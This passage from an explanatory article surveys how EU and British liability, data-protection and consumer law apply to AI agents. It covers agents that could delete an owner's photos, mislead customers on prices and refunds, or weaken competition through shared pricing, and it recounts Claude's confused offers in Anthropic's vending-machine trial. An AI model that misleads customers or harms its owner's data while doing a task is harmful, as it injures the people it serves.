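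Homeowners could therefore claim compensation if a defect in the maintenance agent caused a fire, and so could the shopping agent's owner if the agent deleted their family photos. The directive would not help a rejected job applicant, a shopper who overpaid or the furniture maker's former supplier. The applicant might get compensation under the GDPR, but would have to show an infringement and actual damage. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

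Consumer law can restrict agents that deal with the public. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the British competition authority's March 2026 guidance says it expects traders to have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and to fix problems promptly. British law applies whether a person or an agent misleads the customer, and fines can reach 10 percent of global turnover. The guidance doesn't apply in the EU, but EU consumer law also binds the trader whatever tools it uses. The British authority also warns that pricing agents used by several companies could weaken competition between those companies, which none of the four laws in the tables is designed to address.

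For the past few years, unreliability has probably limited agents more than any law. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's first vending machine trial in 2025, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A bank would keep such an agent away from its payment system even without a regulation. But in the second trial, with better models and another agent acting as chief executive, the business in Anthropic's offices did much better, and models have improved a lot since.

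This limit weakens as agents get better, and companies will have less reason to keep the approval steps they added out of caution. Article 22 would still restrict the lending and recruitment agents, however accurate they became. No such rule applies to the electricity operator. If an engineer now confirms each disconnection, the operator could probably drop that step in 2028 without breaking any of the four laws, as long as someone could supervise the agent effectively and stop it.
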